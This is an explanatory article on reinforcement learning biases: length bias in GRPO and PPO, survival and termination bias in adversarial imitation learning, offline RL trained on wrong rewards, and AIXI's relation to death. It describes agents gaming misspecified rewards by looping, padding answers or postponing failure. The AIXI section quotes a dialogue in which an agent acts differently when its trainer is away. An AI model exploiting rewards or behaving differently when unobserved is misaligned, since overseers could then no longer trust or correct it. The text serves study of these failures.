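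Their fix, *Dr. GRPO*, removes the divisions by length and by standard deviation. They trained the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics questions with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. Answers grew longer under both methods as the model's reward rose, so the divisions don't explain all of the growth. But with GRPO, answers kept growing after the reward began to improve more slowly, and Dr. GRPO largely prevented this. On test questions, the model trained with Dr. GRPO wrote much shorter wrong answers than the one trained with GRPO and was about as accurate.

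### Training on problems the model can't solve

To study PPO when every answer is wrong, Fatemi and colleagues trained a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so its reward was always −0.5. As training went on, the answers got longer and the loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce, went down. Every answer had the same reward, so the reward itself can't have favoured the longer ones.

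Their explanation depends on how PPO estimates advantages. A second network predicts the value V of each unfinished answer. At each token, the program computes the prediction error δ, which is the reward plus the change in V. A token's advantage combines this error with later ones:

A_t = δ_t + λδ_{t+1} + λ²δ_{t+2} + …

The setting λ is usually about 0.95. Only the last token brings a reward r, so its error is R = r − V, where V is the prediction just before the end. That error counts in full for the last token, 95% for the one before it and less than 1% for a token 100 places earlier. Over a long answer, these contributions add up to R/(1 − λ), or 20R. Dividing by the number of tokens T, and switching the sign because training minimises the loss, gives

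average loss ≈ −R / (T(1 − λ))

With R = −0.5, the loss is 0.01 for an answer of 1,000 tokens and 0.001 for one of 10,000. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that PPO favours longer answers when the reward is negative and shorter ones when it is positive. The formula divides by T because the loss is averaged over the answer. Without that division, the total would be −20R for any long answer.

If λ is 1, the final error counts in full for every token, so the sum grows in proportion to T. Dividing by T cancels this growth, and the average loss is about −R at any length. Fatemi and colleagues still recommend a λ below 1, because errors in V otherwise build up over long answers and make training unstable.

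The theorem is weaker than this summary suggests. It allows for an error of up to 20ε in the average loss, where ε is the largest prediction error on any token before the last, and this allowance doesn't shrink as answers get longer. For a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens, errors of 0.0001 per token could outweigh the effect of length if they all had the same sign. The theorem also assumes that the value network never fully learns to predict failure, since R would otherwise be zero. And a lower loss for long answers doesn't by itself make the model write them, because training changes the probabilities of tokens and doesn't set T directly. The two-token example explains the growth in length more directly.

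When trained with GRPO on four olympiad problems it couldn't solve, the model instead shortened its answers to fewer than 80 tokens. When every answer in a group gets the same reward, every advantage is zero, so the reward has no effect on training. Fatemi and colleagues think the answers shrank because of a separate penalty for drifting from the original model, which is probably smaller for short answers.

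### Shortening answers with solvable problems

If negative rewards lengthen answers and positive ones shorten them, training on problems that the model sometimes solves should make it more concise. Fatemi and colleagues tested this by training the same model with PPO on only eight mathematics problems. They measured its accuracy and average answer length on four sets of test questions.

| Test | Accuracy before → after | Tokens before → after |
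|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 84.2% → 81.0% | 4,842 → 1,965 |
| AIME 2024 | 32.5% → 30.0% | 12,104 → 6,752 |
| AMC 2023 | 70.6% → 69.4% | 7,847 → 2,936 |
| MMLU-STEM | 40.6% → 53.1% | 2,597 → 821 |

Answers were 54% shorter on average. Accuracy fell slightly on the three mathematics tests and rose on MMLU-STEM, a set of multiple-choice science and engineering questions. Fatemi and colleagues chose which version of the model to report by looking for short answers with reasonable accuracy, so the table shows results from a favourable point in training. A larger model, with 7 billion parameters, gave answers that were 40% shorter after the same treatment.

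They also found that wrong answers are longer than right ones in many models. On MATH-500, the small model averaged 11,519 tokens when it was wrong and 3,518 when it was right. This gap is weak evidence about training, because hard questions lead to both longer answers and more mistakes. It also appears in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, which isn't a reasoning model, with 815 tokens for wrong answers and 477 for right ones.

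### The dispute over the cause

Fatemi and colleagues agree with Liu and colleagues that GRPO lengthens wrong answers and shortens right ones, but reject their explanation. They point out that a longer answer increases both the divisor and the number of terms in the sum, so the division doesn't simply reduce its penalty. They instead offer a theorem about the end-of-text token, which says that if a wrong answer stops at a certain point, training makes stopping there less likely, so the model tends to keep writing.

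In the theorem, only the last token changes and the earlier ones stay fixed. But each earlier token in a wrong answer was also a choice to continue, and training makes those choices less likely too. In the two-token example, the push against stopping and the push against continuing cancel exactly unless the learner divides by length. The explanation by Liu and colleagues holds up better on this point.

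Fatemi and colleagues also object that removing the division makes the loss 1,000 to 30,000 times larger. The code Liu and colleagues suggest deals with this by dividing every answer's loss by the same constant, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed.

Later work mostly supports the length explanation. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) traced the bias to spreading an answer's advantage evenly over its tokens and scaling it by length. It found that a simpler fine-tuning method produced longer outputs when trained on both right and wrong answers than when trained on right ones alone. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) argued that a harder training set leads to longer responses because the model gets more answers wrong, and that this continues until the model can solve most of the questions. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, still recommends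 Dr. GRPO when responses keep getting longer but accuracy doesn't improve.

The bias may matter less for accuracy. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared what right and wrong answers contribute to training, and found the same performance trends when it repeated the experiments with the unbiased method.

Dr. GRPO also stops dividing by the standard deviation, which makes comparisons with GRPO harder to interpret. That division gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) measured this effect in a simulation of 6,000 questions where answers had no length. Questions at the two extremes received 17.0% of the total push with GRPO and 14.3% with Dr. GRPO. Some of the difference Liu and colleagues saw between the methods could therefore come from a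 different emphasis on hard questions.

GRPO doesn't always make answers longer overall. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), responses shrank almost to nothing under standard GRPO, as the model learned to answer without working through the question. The paper's own method also rewards good reasoning steps. When the researchers removed that method's length penalty, responses grew without limit because longer ones could receive more reward.

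### Charging for each token

A per-token penalty is the obvious way to make answers shorter, and it too changes the objective. It works like the wolf's penalty for time. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −0.5, each token costs c, and the model can always give an instant wrong answer at almost no cost. If it reasons for T tokens and succeeds with probability p, its expected return is 1.5p − 0.5 − cT. Reasoning is better than answering at once only if

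1.5p > cT

With c = 0.001, a question that takes 500 tokens and that the model answers correctly 90% of the time is worth attempting, because the expected gain of 1.35 exceeds the length penalty of 0.5. If a question takes 5,000 tokens and the model answers it correctly 30% of the time, the expected gain is 0.45 and the penalty is 5, so the model gets more reward by giving a wrong answer immediately. That question is worth attempting only if c is below 0.00009, but then 500 tokens of padding on an easy question reduce the reward by less than 0.05.

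Fatemi and colleagues warn that a model may stop early to limit its losses, and that no single penalty suits questions that need different amounts of reasoning. They consider discounting a safer way to encourage short answers, although it can make a distant correct answer count for too little. But discounting also shrinks the penalty for a late mistake. At γ = 0.999, a penalty of 0.5 for a wrong answer shrinks to 0.18 if the answer comes 1,000 tokens later. The model would then have an incentive to postpone wrong answers, as in the game with a pause button. Scoring wrong answers as 0 avoids this, because discounting doesn't change a reward of 0.

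Another option is to reward brevity only when the answer is right. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) does this, and guarantees every correct answer a minimum reward regardless of length. If wrong answers can also earn the brevity bonus, GRPO can amplify it. *EFRame* (2025) points out that when every answer in a group is wrong, only length distinguishes them, so the shortest ones get a positive advantage.

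Some reward designs deliberately favor longer wrong answers. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, describes a method called Autothink that lowers the reward for right answers as they get longer and raises it for wrong answers as they get longer. This is meant to make the model concise when it succeeds and thorough when it struggles. Dividing by length creates the same preference by accident.

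## When the reward is learned, constant or wrong

Designers chose most of the rewards discussed so far. In imitation learning, a network produces the reward during training, using examples of an expert doing the task. When episodes can end early, the agent sometimes still learns a surprising amount even if researchers freeze that network or replace the rewards with meaningless numbers.

### Rewards from a discriminator

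*Adversarial imitation learning* trains the agent's policy against a second network, the *discriminator*. The discriminator takes a single step (a state and the action taken in it) and estimates the probability D that the step came from the expert rather than the agent. The agent gets more reward for steps with a higher D, so it learns to act like the expert, while the discriminator keeps training on the agent's latest attempts. The best-known version is Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon published in 2016.

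Three formulas for turning D into a reward are common:

| D | −log(1 − D) | log D | log D − log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | −2.30 | −2.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.30 | −0.11 | 2.20 |

All three formulas increase with D, so each gives the higher reward to whichever of two steps looks more like the expert's. But D lies between 0 and 1, so the first formula is always positive and the second always negative. With the usual death reward of zero, the first acts like an alive bonus and the second like a step penalty, whatever the expert did. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) call the resulting tendencies *survival bias* and *termination bias* in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*.

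### A loop that beats the demonstration

Kostrikov and colleagues showed the problem with positive rewards in a task with three states. The expert moves from the first state to the second, then finishes at the goal. From the second state, the agent can also step back to the first.

Suppose the agent steps back once before finishing, so its four steps are forward, back, forward, finish. Forward steps make up half of the agent's steps and half of the expert's, so D is 0.5 for them. Finishing makes up a quarter of the agent's steps and half of the expert's, so D is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25), or 2/3. The expert never steps back, so D is 0 for that step. Under −log(1 − D), the rewards are 0.69 for going forward, 1.10 for finishing and 0 for stepping back. (The original example uses base-10 logarithms, which gives smaller numbers in the same proportion.)

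With γ = 0.99, the expert's route has a return of 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.78. The detour has a return of 0.69 + 0 + 0.98 × 0.69 + 0.97 × 1.10 = 2.44, so the agent gets more reward for taking the detour than for copying the expert. Going back and forth forever has a return of 34.8. The detour is worse than the expert's route only if γ is below about 0.73.

Training the discriminator longer doesn't necessarily help. Half the steps in an endless loop are still forward steps, and D stays at 0.5 for them. The reward for finishing does rise, because only the expert now takes that step and D approaches 1. But programs usually cap this reward by keeping 1 − D above some small number. If that number is 10⁻⁸, the reward for finishing is at most 18.4, while an agent in the second state can get 34.5 by looping.

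Jena and colleagues made a more general argument. They imagined a perfect discriminator that gives a reward of R for the expert's action and 0 for any other. An agent one step from the goal can finish and get R. It can also alternate between a wrong action and a right one, which gives

γR + γ³R + γ⁵R + … = γR/(1 − γ²)

Looping is at least as good as finishing if γ ≥ 1 − γ², which means a γ of about 0.618 or more. At γ = 0.99, looping is worth 49.7R. The argument assumes the agent can undo a wrong move, as it can in most mazes.

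### Learning without demonstrations

To test how much an agent can learn from the reward's sign alone, Kostrikov and colleagues trained a hopper with a discriminator that always output 0.5. The agent had no demonstrations and received a constant reward of 0.69 per step. It still scored about 1,000, which was a third of the expert's score and more than the score from *behavioural cloning*, which trains a network to predict the expert's action in each state. Standing still earns about as much, so the agent may have learned only to stay upright.

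The same formula failed on tasks the agent was supposed to finish. A simulated Kuka robot arm had to reach one of three blocks, or push one block next to another, as quickly as possible. People recorded 600 demonstrations with a virtual-reality headset. The discriminator trained normally, but the agent completely failed to imitate the demonstrations.

Jena and colleagues tested both signs on five small grid tasks from a package called Minigrid, with 1,000 demonstrations of about ten steps each. In *Empty* and *DoorKey*, the episode ends only at the goal, apart from a time limit. The other three can also end in failure:

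- *GoToDoor* ends when the agent opens any of four doors, but only the red one counts as success.
- *RedBlueDoors* ends when the agent opens the blue door, which counts only if it has already opened the red one.
- *DistShift* ends at the goal or in lava.

They also ran each formula with D fixed at 0.5, so that the agent learned nothing from the demonstrations. The table gives success rates in per cent.

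| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant +0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| log D | 100 | 100 | 93 | 83 | 85 |
| Constant −0.69 | 100 | 25 | 38 | 0 | 65 |

Agents with positive rewards almost never finished before the time limit. Agents with a constant penalty solved *Empty* every time without demonstrations, because reaching the goal was the only way to stop the penalties. In *RedBlueDoors*, the quickest way to end the episode is to open the blue door immediately, which is always wrong. In *GoToDoor*, an agent that opens the nearest door should be right a quarter of the time. The paper reports that 25% success rate in its text, but 38% in its table.

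### Learning the death reward

Kostrikov and colleagues' remedy, *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, learns a reward for death instead of implicitly setting it to zero. The program extends each expert or agent episode that reached a real ending with a step into an absorbing state and a step from that state to itself. An extra input, set to 1 only in the absorbing state, lets the discriminator recognise that state.

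The death reward then depends on what the expert did. If the expert reaches a goal and the episode ends there, absorbing steps are common in the demonstrations, so they get a high D. If the expert never falls, absorbing steps appear only in the agent's data and get a low D. In the three-state example, an agent that copies the expert perfectly has a D of 0.5 everywhere, including after the goal, so it earns 0.69 per step forever. This is worth 69, about twice as much as the endless loop. With this change, the Kuka arm quickly learned to imitate the human demonstrations.

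*What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) tested the reward formulas with and without the absorbing state. Without it, −log(1 − D) did much better than the other formulas on tasks where episodes vary in length. Adding the absorbing state removed that advantage, which suggests that the agents had been learning largely from the reward's sign and not from the expert. The two-signed formula then did best with demonstrations from trained agents, while −log(1 − D) did best with human ones.

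Jena and colleagues object that a single learned death reward can't distinguish good endings from bad ones. In *GoToDoor*, the expert always opens the red door and enters the absorbing state. An agent that opens a blue door enters the same state and gets the same death reward. With γ = 0.99, staying there forever is worth 99 times the reward for a single step there. Opening the wrong door lowers the reward on only one step, so the learner can easily miss the difference.

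In their tests, Discriminator-Actor-Critic succeeded 26% of the time on *GoToDoor*, 70% on *RedBlueDoors* and 76% on *DistShift*, worse than plain log D on all three. They had written their own version, which learned only from the agent's latest attempts, while the original also reuses old ones. That change could explain some of the shortfall, since their version also succeeded only 83% of the time on *DoorKey*, which has no bad ending. The objection still applies to both versions. Separate absorbing states for success and failure would answer it, but someone would have to tell the program which endings were successes and which were failures.

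### A reward that can take either sign

Jena and colleagues instead recommend log D − log(1 − D), which they call a *neutral* reward because it can be positive or negative. Their argument again uses a perfect discriminator, which now gives R for the expert's action and −R for any other. An agent one step from the goal gets R by finishing. If it loops, it gets

−R + γR − γ²R + … = −R/(1 + γ)

This is negative for every γ, so finishing is always better. Ending the episode with a wrong action is also worse, because it gives −R on the last step instead of R. In the grid tasks with bad endings, the neutral reward succeeded 97%, 91% and 97% of the time. It far outperformed −log(1 − D) but beat log D by only 4 to 12 percentage points, based on three training runs, so the evidence that it removes termination bias is fairly thin.

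Kostrikov and colleagues had already found that this formula can make agents end episodes early. The two findings are compatible because the proof concerns an agent that can already choose the expert's actions. If an untrained agent matches the expert with probability q on each step, its average reward is (2q − 1)R per step, which is negative when q is below one half. At q = 0.3, the agent loses 0.4R per step and does better to end the episode. A real discriminator easily recognises a beginner's steps, so most rewards are negative early in training, and the reward becomes neutral only once the agent is hard to tell from the expert.

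Wang (2021), in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, tested eight formulas on six simulated control tasks, with scores scaled so that the expert gets 1. In Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and BipedalWalker, the robot can end the episode by failing. The table shows three of the formulas on every task except BipedalWalker:

| Reward | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah | Reacher |
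|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 1.01 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.91 |
| log D | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 1.10 | 0.89 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 1.11 | 0.91 |

In HalfCheetah and Reacher (a robot arm), episodes run to the time limit whatever the agent does, and all eight formulas scored at least 0.88. Since the formulas and the learning algorithm were the same in every task, this is strong evidence that the reward's sign affects learning through episode termination.

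Wang concludes that survival bias may be less common than people think. But five of the six tasks have no ending that counts as success, so a bias towards staying alive could do little harm in them. Another of Wang's formulas does show that a positive reward, like an oversized alive bonus, can give the agent too much for doing the task badly. This reward, e^D, is never below 1, so the least expert-like step earns more than a third as much as a perfect one. It scored 0.56 on Hopper and 0.24 on Walker2d, while using D itself as the reward scored above 1 on both. The learning algorithm matters too. On BipedalWalker, the neutral reward scored only 0.32 with one algorithm but worked very well with another.

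Researchers still adjust the reward's sign by hand. *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation* (2025) notes that a stronger discriminator lowers the average reward, so simulated cars have less incentive to avoid colliding or driving off the road, both of which end the episode. Its method adds an offset to the reward at every step and changes the offset during training to keep the average reward at a chosen target. For example, if the average is −1.5 and the target is 0.5, the offset is 2.

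*Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) shifts the learned reward in the other direction for robots that handle objects, because success ends the episode in many of these tasks. The method caps the learned reward and subtracts the cap from every reward, which makes them all negative. Both methods require the designer to know whether the agent should seek or avoid the end of the episode. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) automates part of the choice by using a language model to search for better reward formulas.

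### One bit of information

*DERAIL* includes a pair of tasks, one with a reward of +1 per step and the other with −1, that can detect these biases in a few minutes of computing. Freire and colleagues ran three implementations of GAIL on both tasks. Two matched the expert when the agent should stay and did worse than random when it should leave. The third did the opposite. Testing on only one task would have made some implementations look perfect and others useless.

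They also tested a method that learns rewards from comparisons between short clips of behaviour. The implementation compared clips of equal length and ignored episode endings. Since every step in these tasks has the same reward, every comparison was a tie and gave the reward network nothing to learn from. The network kept its random starting values, so chance determined whether the agent learned to stay or leave. Its results over 15 runs ranged from expert level to no better than random.

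One of the GAIL implementations that favoured staying in the episode came from the software library *imitation*. Its documentation now warns against variable-length episodes, because in CartPole and MountainCar a method can solve the task by learning only the sign of the reward. The designer's choice of when to end the episode provides the rest of the information needed. That information is still there when the death reward is learned, but every method can then exploit it equally.

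*imitation* recommends testing on fixed-length episodes, where the simulation continues after the pole falls. A constant reward then gives every policy the same return, so the agent can't learn anything from it. By default, the library blocks training with GAIL and similar methods on variable-length tasks. Users can override this to study the bias, or when the termination condition is trivial compared with the task, as with a robot that must solve a Rubik's cube without falling over. The check doesn't apply to behavioural cloning, which learns from individual steps and so can't exploit episode length.

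The same bit can be useful for an agent that has to work and not just pass a test. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) studies *contrastive reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns to reach goals by estimating which future states tend to follow each action. This method can overrate fatal actions. Suppose the goal state makes up 20% of the recorded future, weighted by discounting, after each of two actions, but one of them kills the agent after ten steps. With γ = 0.99, those ten steps carry only 9.6% of the weight of an endless future, so the fatal action's true figure is 1.9%. A method that compares only the recorded futures rates the two actions equally. The paper corrects for the missing weight using only the signal that an episode ended in failure. This correction improved survival and success at reaching goals in simulated navigation and walking tasks.

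### Staying within the data

Agents can also learn to survive for a reason that has nothing to do with the reward's sign. *Offline reinforcement learning* trains an agent on a fixed set of recorded steps, with no chance to try anything new. If the agent overestimates an action that is rare in the data, no later experience will correct it. Many offline methods are therefore deliberately pessimistic. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, gives the formula for one of them, *pessimistic value iteration*:

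Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + average of V(s′) − Γ(s, a)

The penalty Γ is large for actions with little data and small for common ones. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that this encourages the agent to stay within the recorded data and lets it compete with any policy that the data cover well.

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained such agents on standard datasets after replacing the true rewards with zeros, random numbers from 0 to 1, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. The table shows scores for one pessimistic method, ATAC, on a scale where random behaviour scores about 0 and an expert about 100. "Medium" data come from a partly trained agent, "replay" data from that agent's attempts throughout training, and "medium-expert" data from a mixture of medium and expert behaviour.

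| Dataset | Average in the data | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, medium replay | 15.0 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker2d, medium | 62.0 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 40.7 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 64.4 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

On the medium Hopper data, all three wrong rewards led to better scores than the true one. The recorded episodes lasted 457 steps on average, but agents trained on the wrong rewards stayed upright for at least 997 of the 1,000 steps. The negated reward penalises the hopper for being upright and moving forward, so by the sign rule it should have encouraged falling.

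Li and colleagues had removed the final step of each fall from the data, so falling wasn't attractive. The record of a failed run broke off with no termination flag to mark the future as worth zero, and a pessimistic method assumes the worst about what comes next. With γ = 0.99, ATAC's settings allow value estimates as low as −200, twice as bad as losing 1 on every step forever. If the final steps had stayed in the data, each fall would have led to an absorbing state, and the agent could have stayed within the data by falling.

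Their theory gives three conditions for learning a good policy from a wrong reward:

- The method is pessimistic enough.
- The data cover the states and actions that the best policy would use.
- The data have a *positive bias*, which means that any policy that stays within the data and does well on the wrong reward also does well on the true one.

Episode length often creates this bias. In most of the Hopper and Walker2d datasets, bad runs end early, so longer runs have higher scores. HalfCheetah episodes always last 1,000 steps, so their length is unrelated to quality. Agents trained with wrong rewards scored little better than the data's average on its medium dataset and much worse than the average on its medium-expert dataset. Replay data contain many ways to stay upright, so the agent needs the true reward to choose among them. Expert data have a different kind of positive bias, because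 an agent can stay within them only by acting like the expert. On expert Hopper data, ATAC scored above 110 with every reward.

The agent benefits from this only if it plans ahead. Li and colleagues built a small grid with a key worth +1 and lava worth −1. Runs that touched the lava stopped early, while the agent could stay at the key forever. Pessimistic value iteration learned the same successful policy from all three wrong rewards. Behavioural cloning failed because an action that is common in the data can still lead to states with no further data.

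An agent that stays within the data can also fall well short of doing the task. In the dataset of random Hopper behaviour, the robot falls after 22 steps on average. ATAC trained on these data with the negated reward learned to stay up for 959 steps, compared with 79 with the true reward. Its score with the negated reward was 30.5, close to what a hopper would get by standing still for the whole episode.

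In tasks where the agent should finish quickly, the bias depends on how the programmer labels success. Li and colleagues tested 15 robot-arm manipulation tasks. They marked success as an ending, which the learner treats as lasting forever, and cut off failed attempts after 500 steps as time-outs, so the successful runs were in effect the longest. On a peg-insertion task, ATAC succeeded 83% to 92% of the time with wrong rewards and 82% with the true reward, while behavioural cloning succeeded 58% of the time. On a drawer-opening task, ATAC succeeded only 35% of the time with zero rewards and 72% with the true reward, while behavioural cloning succeeded 88% of the time. Without the success label, every run would last 500 steps and this bias would generally disappear.

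The method matters as well. Conservative Q-learning, another offline method, scored 81.4 on the medium Walker2d data with the true reward and 2.0 when every reward was set to zero. But it scored only 2.1 with the true reward once the falls were removed, so the wrong reward alone doesn't explain the drop.

The true reward also influenced these results through the choice of settings. For each dataset and wrong reward, Li and colleagues tried up to four settings that affect how pessimistic the method is, and kept the one that scored best on the true reward. Someone who didn't know the true reward couldn't choose a setting this way.

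They also tested whether pessimism can keep an agent safe. They deleted every unsafe step from a set of safety benchmarks and trained ATAC on the rest. It stayed within the allowed level of unsafe behaviour on nine of the 16 tasks, but reached several times that level on all four tasks that involve circling.

Because of the same tendency, an offline agent may learn the wrong behaviour even from the right reward if the data favour that behaviour. Li and colleagues give racial and gender biases in data as examples, and warn that relabelling the rewards wouldn't easily correct them. They recommend routinely training offline methods on wrong rewards to check how much of a good score comes from the data alone.

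## AIXI and the theorem that shifting rewards reverses its attitude to death

For the agents described so far, someone had to decide which events counted as an ending. AIXI, an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is defined by a formula that no computer can evaluate exactly, and it has no episodes or termination flag. But the formula assigns zero value to everything after the agent's experience stops, so shifting the rewards can change whether AIXI avoids death or seeks it.

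### An agent that considers every computable world

At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives a *percept*, which consists of an observation and a reward. Because the environment is unknown, AIXI assigns a weight to a hypothesis for every environment that a computer program can describe. Each hypothesis gives a probability for the next percept, based on the next action and all past actions and percepts.

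Simpler hypotheses start with more weight. The initial weight of a hypothesis ν is usually 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A hypothesis that needs ten more bits than another starts with 1/1,024 of its weight. After each percept, AIXI multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability the hypothesis assigned to that percept, and rescales the weights. AIXI's forecast, written ξ, is the weighted average of all the hypotheses' forecasts. Ray Solomonoff introduced this way of predicting in 1964.

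AIXI takes the action with the highest expected return. It calculates each action's expected return by averaging over the percepts that the action might bring, assuming that it will also pick the best action at every later step.

AIXI learns to predict the results of its own behaviour in any computable environment, and makes few errors along the way. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) points out that this holds only for the actions AIXI takes. It may stay wrong about the others forever. Actions that might be fatal are especially hard to learn about, because the agent may not survive trying them.

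Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved by contradiction that no program can compute AIXI's choices. If one could, another program could use it to simulate an environment that checks each of the agent's actions against AIXI's choice. This environment would give a reward of 0 for as long as the two match, and a reward of 1 on every step after the agent first does something else. AIXI would learn to expect 0 from its own choices. But the environment is one of AIXI's hypotheses, with a fixed starting weight, so AIXI would always expect a little more than 0 from doing something else. It would therefore do something else, which contradicts the assumption that the program had computed its choices.

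### A player outside the game

Because AIXI is not computable, none of its hypotheses about the world can contain an exact copy of itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that if the environment contains a second AIXI, the true environment isn't among the first one's hypotheses, and the usual guarantees about its learning no longer apply.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, where the percepts are the screen and the actions are the buttons. The percepts can affect which action AIXI picks, but nothing in the environment can change the rule it uses to pick, just as nothing in the game can change how the player thinks. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls such agents "dualistic" because they are made of different stuff from the world and interact with it only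 through fixed channels.

A real machine has no such protection, because a close approximation of AIXI would run on hardware that obeys the same physics as its surroundings.

### The anvil problem

*Anvil Problem*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, quotes a prediction by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, that AIXI and a computable variant called AIXItl would sooner or later "drop an anvil" on themselves out of curiosity. AIXI's calculation assumes that it will go on choosing the best action at every future step, and it cannot represent the possibility that the anvil would destroy the computer doing the choosing.

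*The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014) defends this worry in a dialogue. One character suggests training AIXI with small penalties as it approaches a cliff. Bensinger replies that AIXI might still suspect a large reward at the bottom, since mild penalties near the edge reveal little about what follows a fall. It might also notice that the penalties come only when the trainer's hand is near the punishment button, and go over the edge when the trainer is away. It could even conclude that it would be better off without its clumsy robot body, because nothing in its model makes its actions depend on having one.

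Bensinger also argues that AIXI has little reason to expect its percepts to turn into a permanent "death" signal. For any program that reproduces its history and then switches to that signal, a simpler one reproduces the same history and continues without the switch. He compares this to a person who keeps getting cut and burned while trying to make toast. The person should expect more injuries, but has no reason to think the next attempt will end the universe.

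Readers raised several objections. One pointed out that small children would kill themselves by the same sort of mistake if their parents didn't watch them, so a learner can need supervision without having a fatal flaw. Another reported Hutter's view that the problem wouldn't matter in practice, because an agent with a camera would see its own arm move when it acts and could learn a model of most of its hardware that way. A third, replying under *The Problem with AIXI*, said that AIXI does consider histories that end, because some of the programs in its list run forever without producing another percept.

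Bensinger agreed that his criticism would be badly wrong if AIXI started without a conception of death but eventually arrived at one. To avoid the anvil, AIXI may not need much of a conception of death, only an expectation that dropping the anvil will lead to less reward than leaving it alone.

Other researchers have tried to model the agent as part of its world. One approach gives the hypotheses access to a reflective oracle so that they can include agents like AIXI. Another, Self-AIXI, makes the agent uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went furthest by treating the agent as a collection of bits in the memory of the machine that computes its universe. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that we can learn much about intelligence from a theory with so few assumptions.

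They studied the most direct change, predicting actions and percepts with a single set of hypotheses. They proved that if an adversary picks the actions, this version can fail to learn even an environment in which the reward copies the action. Nobody knows whether it would fail when choosing its own actions.

All these proposals change AIXI. The third reply to Bensinger concerns the standard version, whose forecasts already leave room for an ending.

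### Forecasts that add up to less than one

An ordinary forecast gives probabilities that sum to 1, such as 0.7 for rain and 0.3 for no rain. A *semimeasure* is a forecast whose probabilities can sum to less than 1. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example for a sequence of zeros and ones. The first symbol is 0 with probability ¼ and 1 with probability ¼, which leaves ½ unaccounted for. Each later symbol is 0 or 1 with probability ½ each. The sequence behaves like fair coin tosses that have a ½ chance of never starting.

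The missing amount is the *semimeasure loss*. It can depend on the history and, for an agent, on the action:

L = 1 − (sum of the probabilities of all possible next percepts)

AIXI's forecasts have such gaps because some programs stop producing output. Suppose the only hypotheses about a sequence were three programs. The first, with weight ½, prints zeros forever. The second, with weight ¼, prints ones forever. The third, also with weight ¼, prints a single 0, then runs forever without printing anything else.

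If the first symbol is 0, it rules out the program that prints ones, and the remaining weights of ½ and ¼ rescale to ⅔ and ⅓. The forecast for the second symbol is then 0 with probability ⅔ and 1 with probability 0, so the loss is ⅓. A second 0 would rule out the silent program too, and the loss would fall to zero.

No general method can find every program that goes silent, so we can't simply remove them. A program might print one symbol and then search for a counterexample to an unsolved conjecture, printing the next symbol only if it finds one. An observer who has waited a long time can't tell whether the program is slow or will never print again. This is a form of the *halting problem*, which Alan Turing proved no algorithm can solve in every case.

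AIXI's list therefore includes the programs that stop producing output. Including them allows a computer to approximate ξ from below. It runs more and more programs for longer and longer, and raises its estimate of each probability as their output appears. The estimates approach the true values, although the computer can't determine how close they are.

One can define a mixture without the silent programs, but Leike and Hutter list it among the quantities that no computer can approximate from below, or even with estimates that go up and down before they settle. Another option is *normalisation*, which scales up the remaining probabilities until they sum to 1. A computer can approximate the result, but not from below.

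### Missing probability as death

Leike and Hutter spoke informally of an environment "ending" when it produces no further percept, and said that their proofs didn't depend on this interpretation. A year later, Martin and colleagues turned the interpretation into a definition, under which an agent dies at a step if it acts and the environment returns no percept. The probability of death at that step is then the semimeasure loss L.

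The definition fits how these agents work. A policy takes a history that ends in a percept and returns the next action, so if the percept never comes, the policy has no input and the agent can't act again. The definition can also represent any pattern of death risks, even one that varies with the history, because some semimeasure has exactly that pattern of losses. Researchers dispute whether the gaps in AIXI's own forecasts represent a chance of death, but the theorems assume they do.

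Most of the results concern a simpler agent, AIμ, which plans as AIXI does but knows the true environment μ from the start. The loss in μ is the true risk of death, which AIXI estimates using the loss in its mixture ξ.

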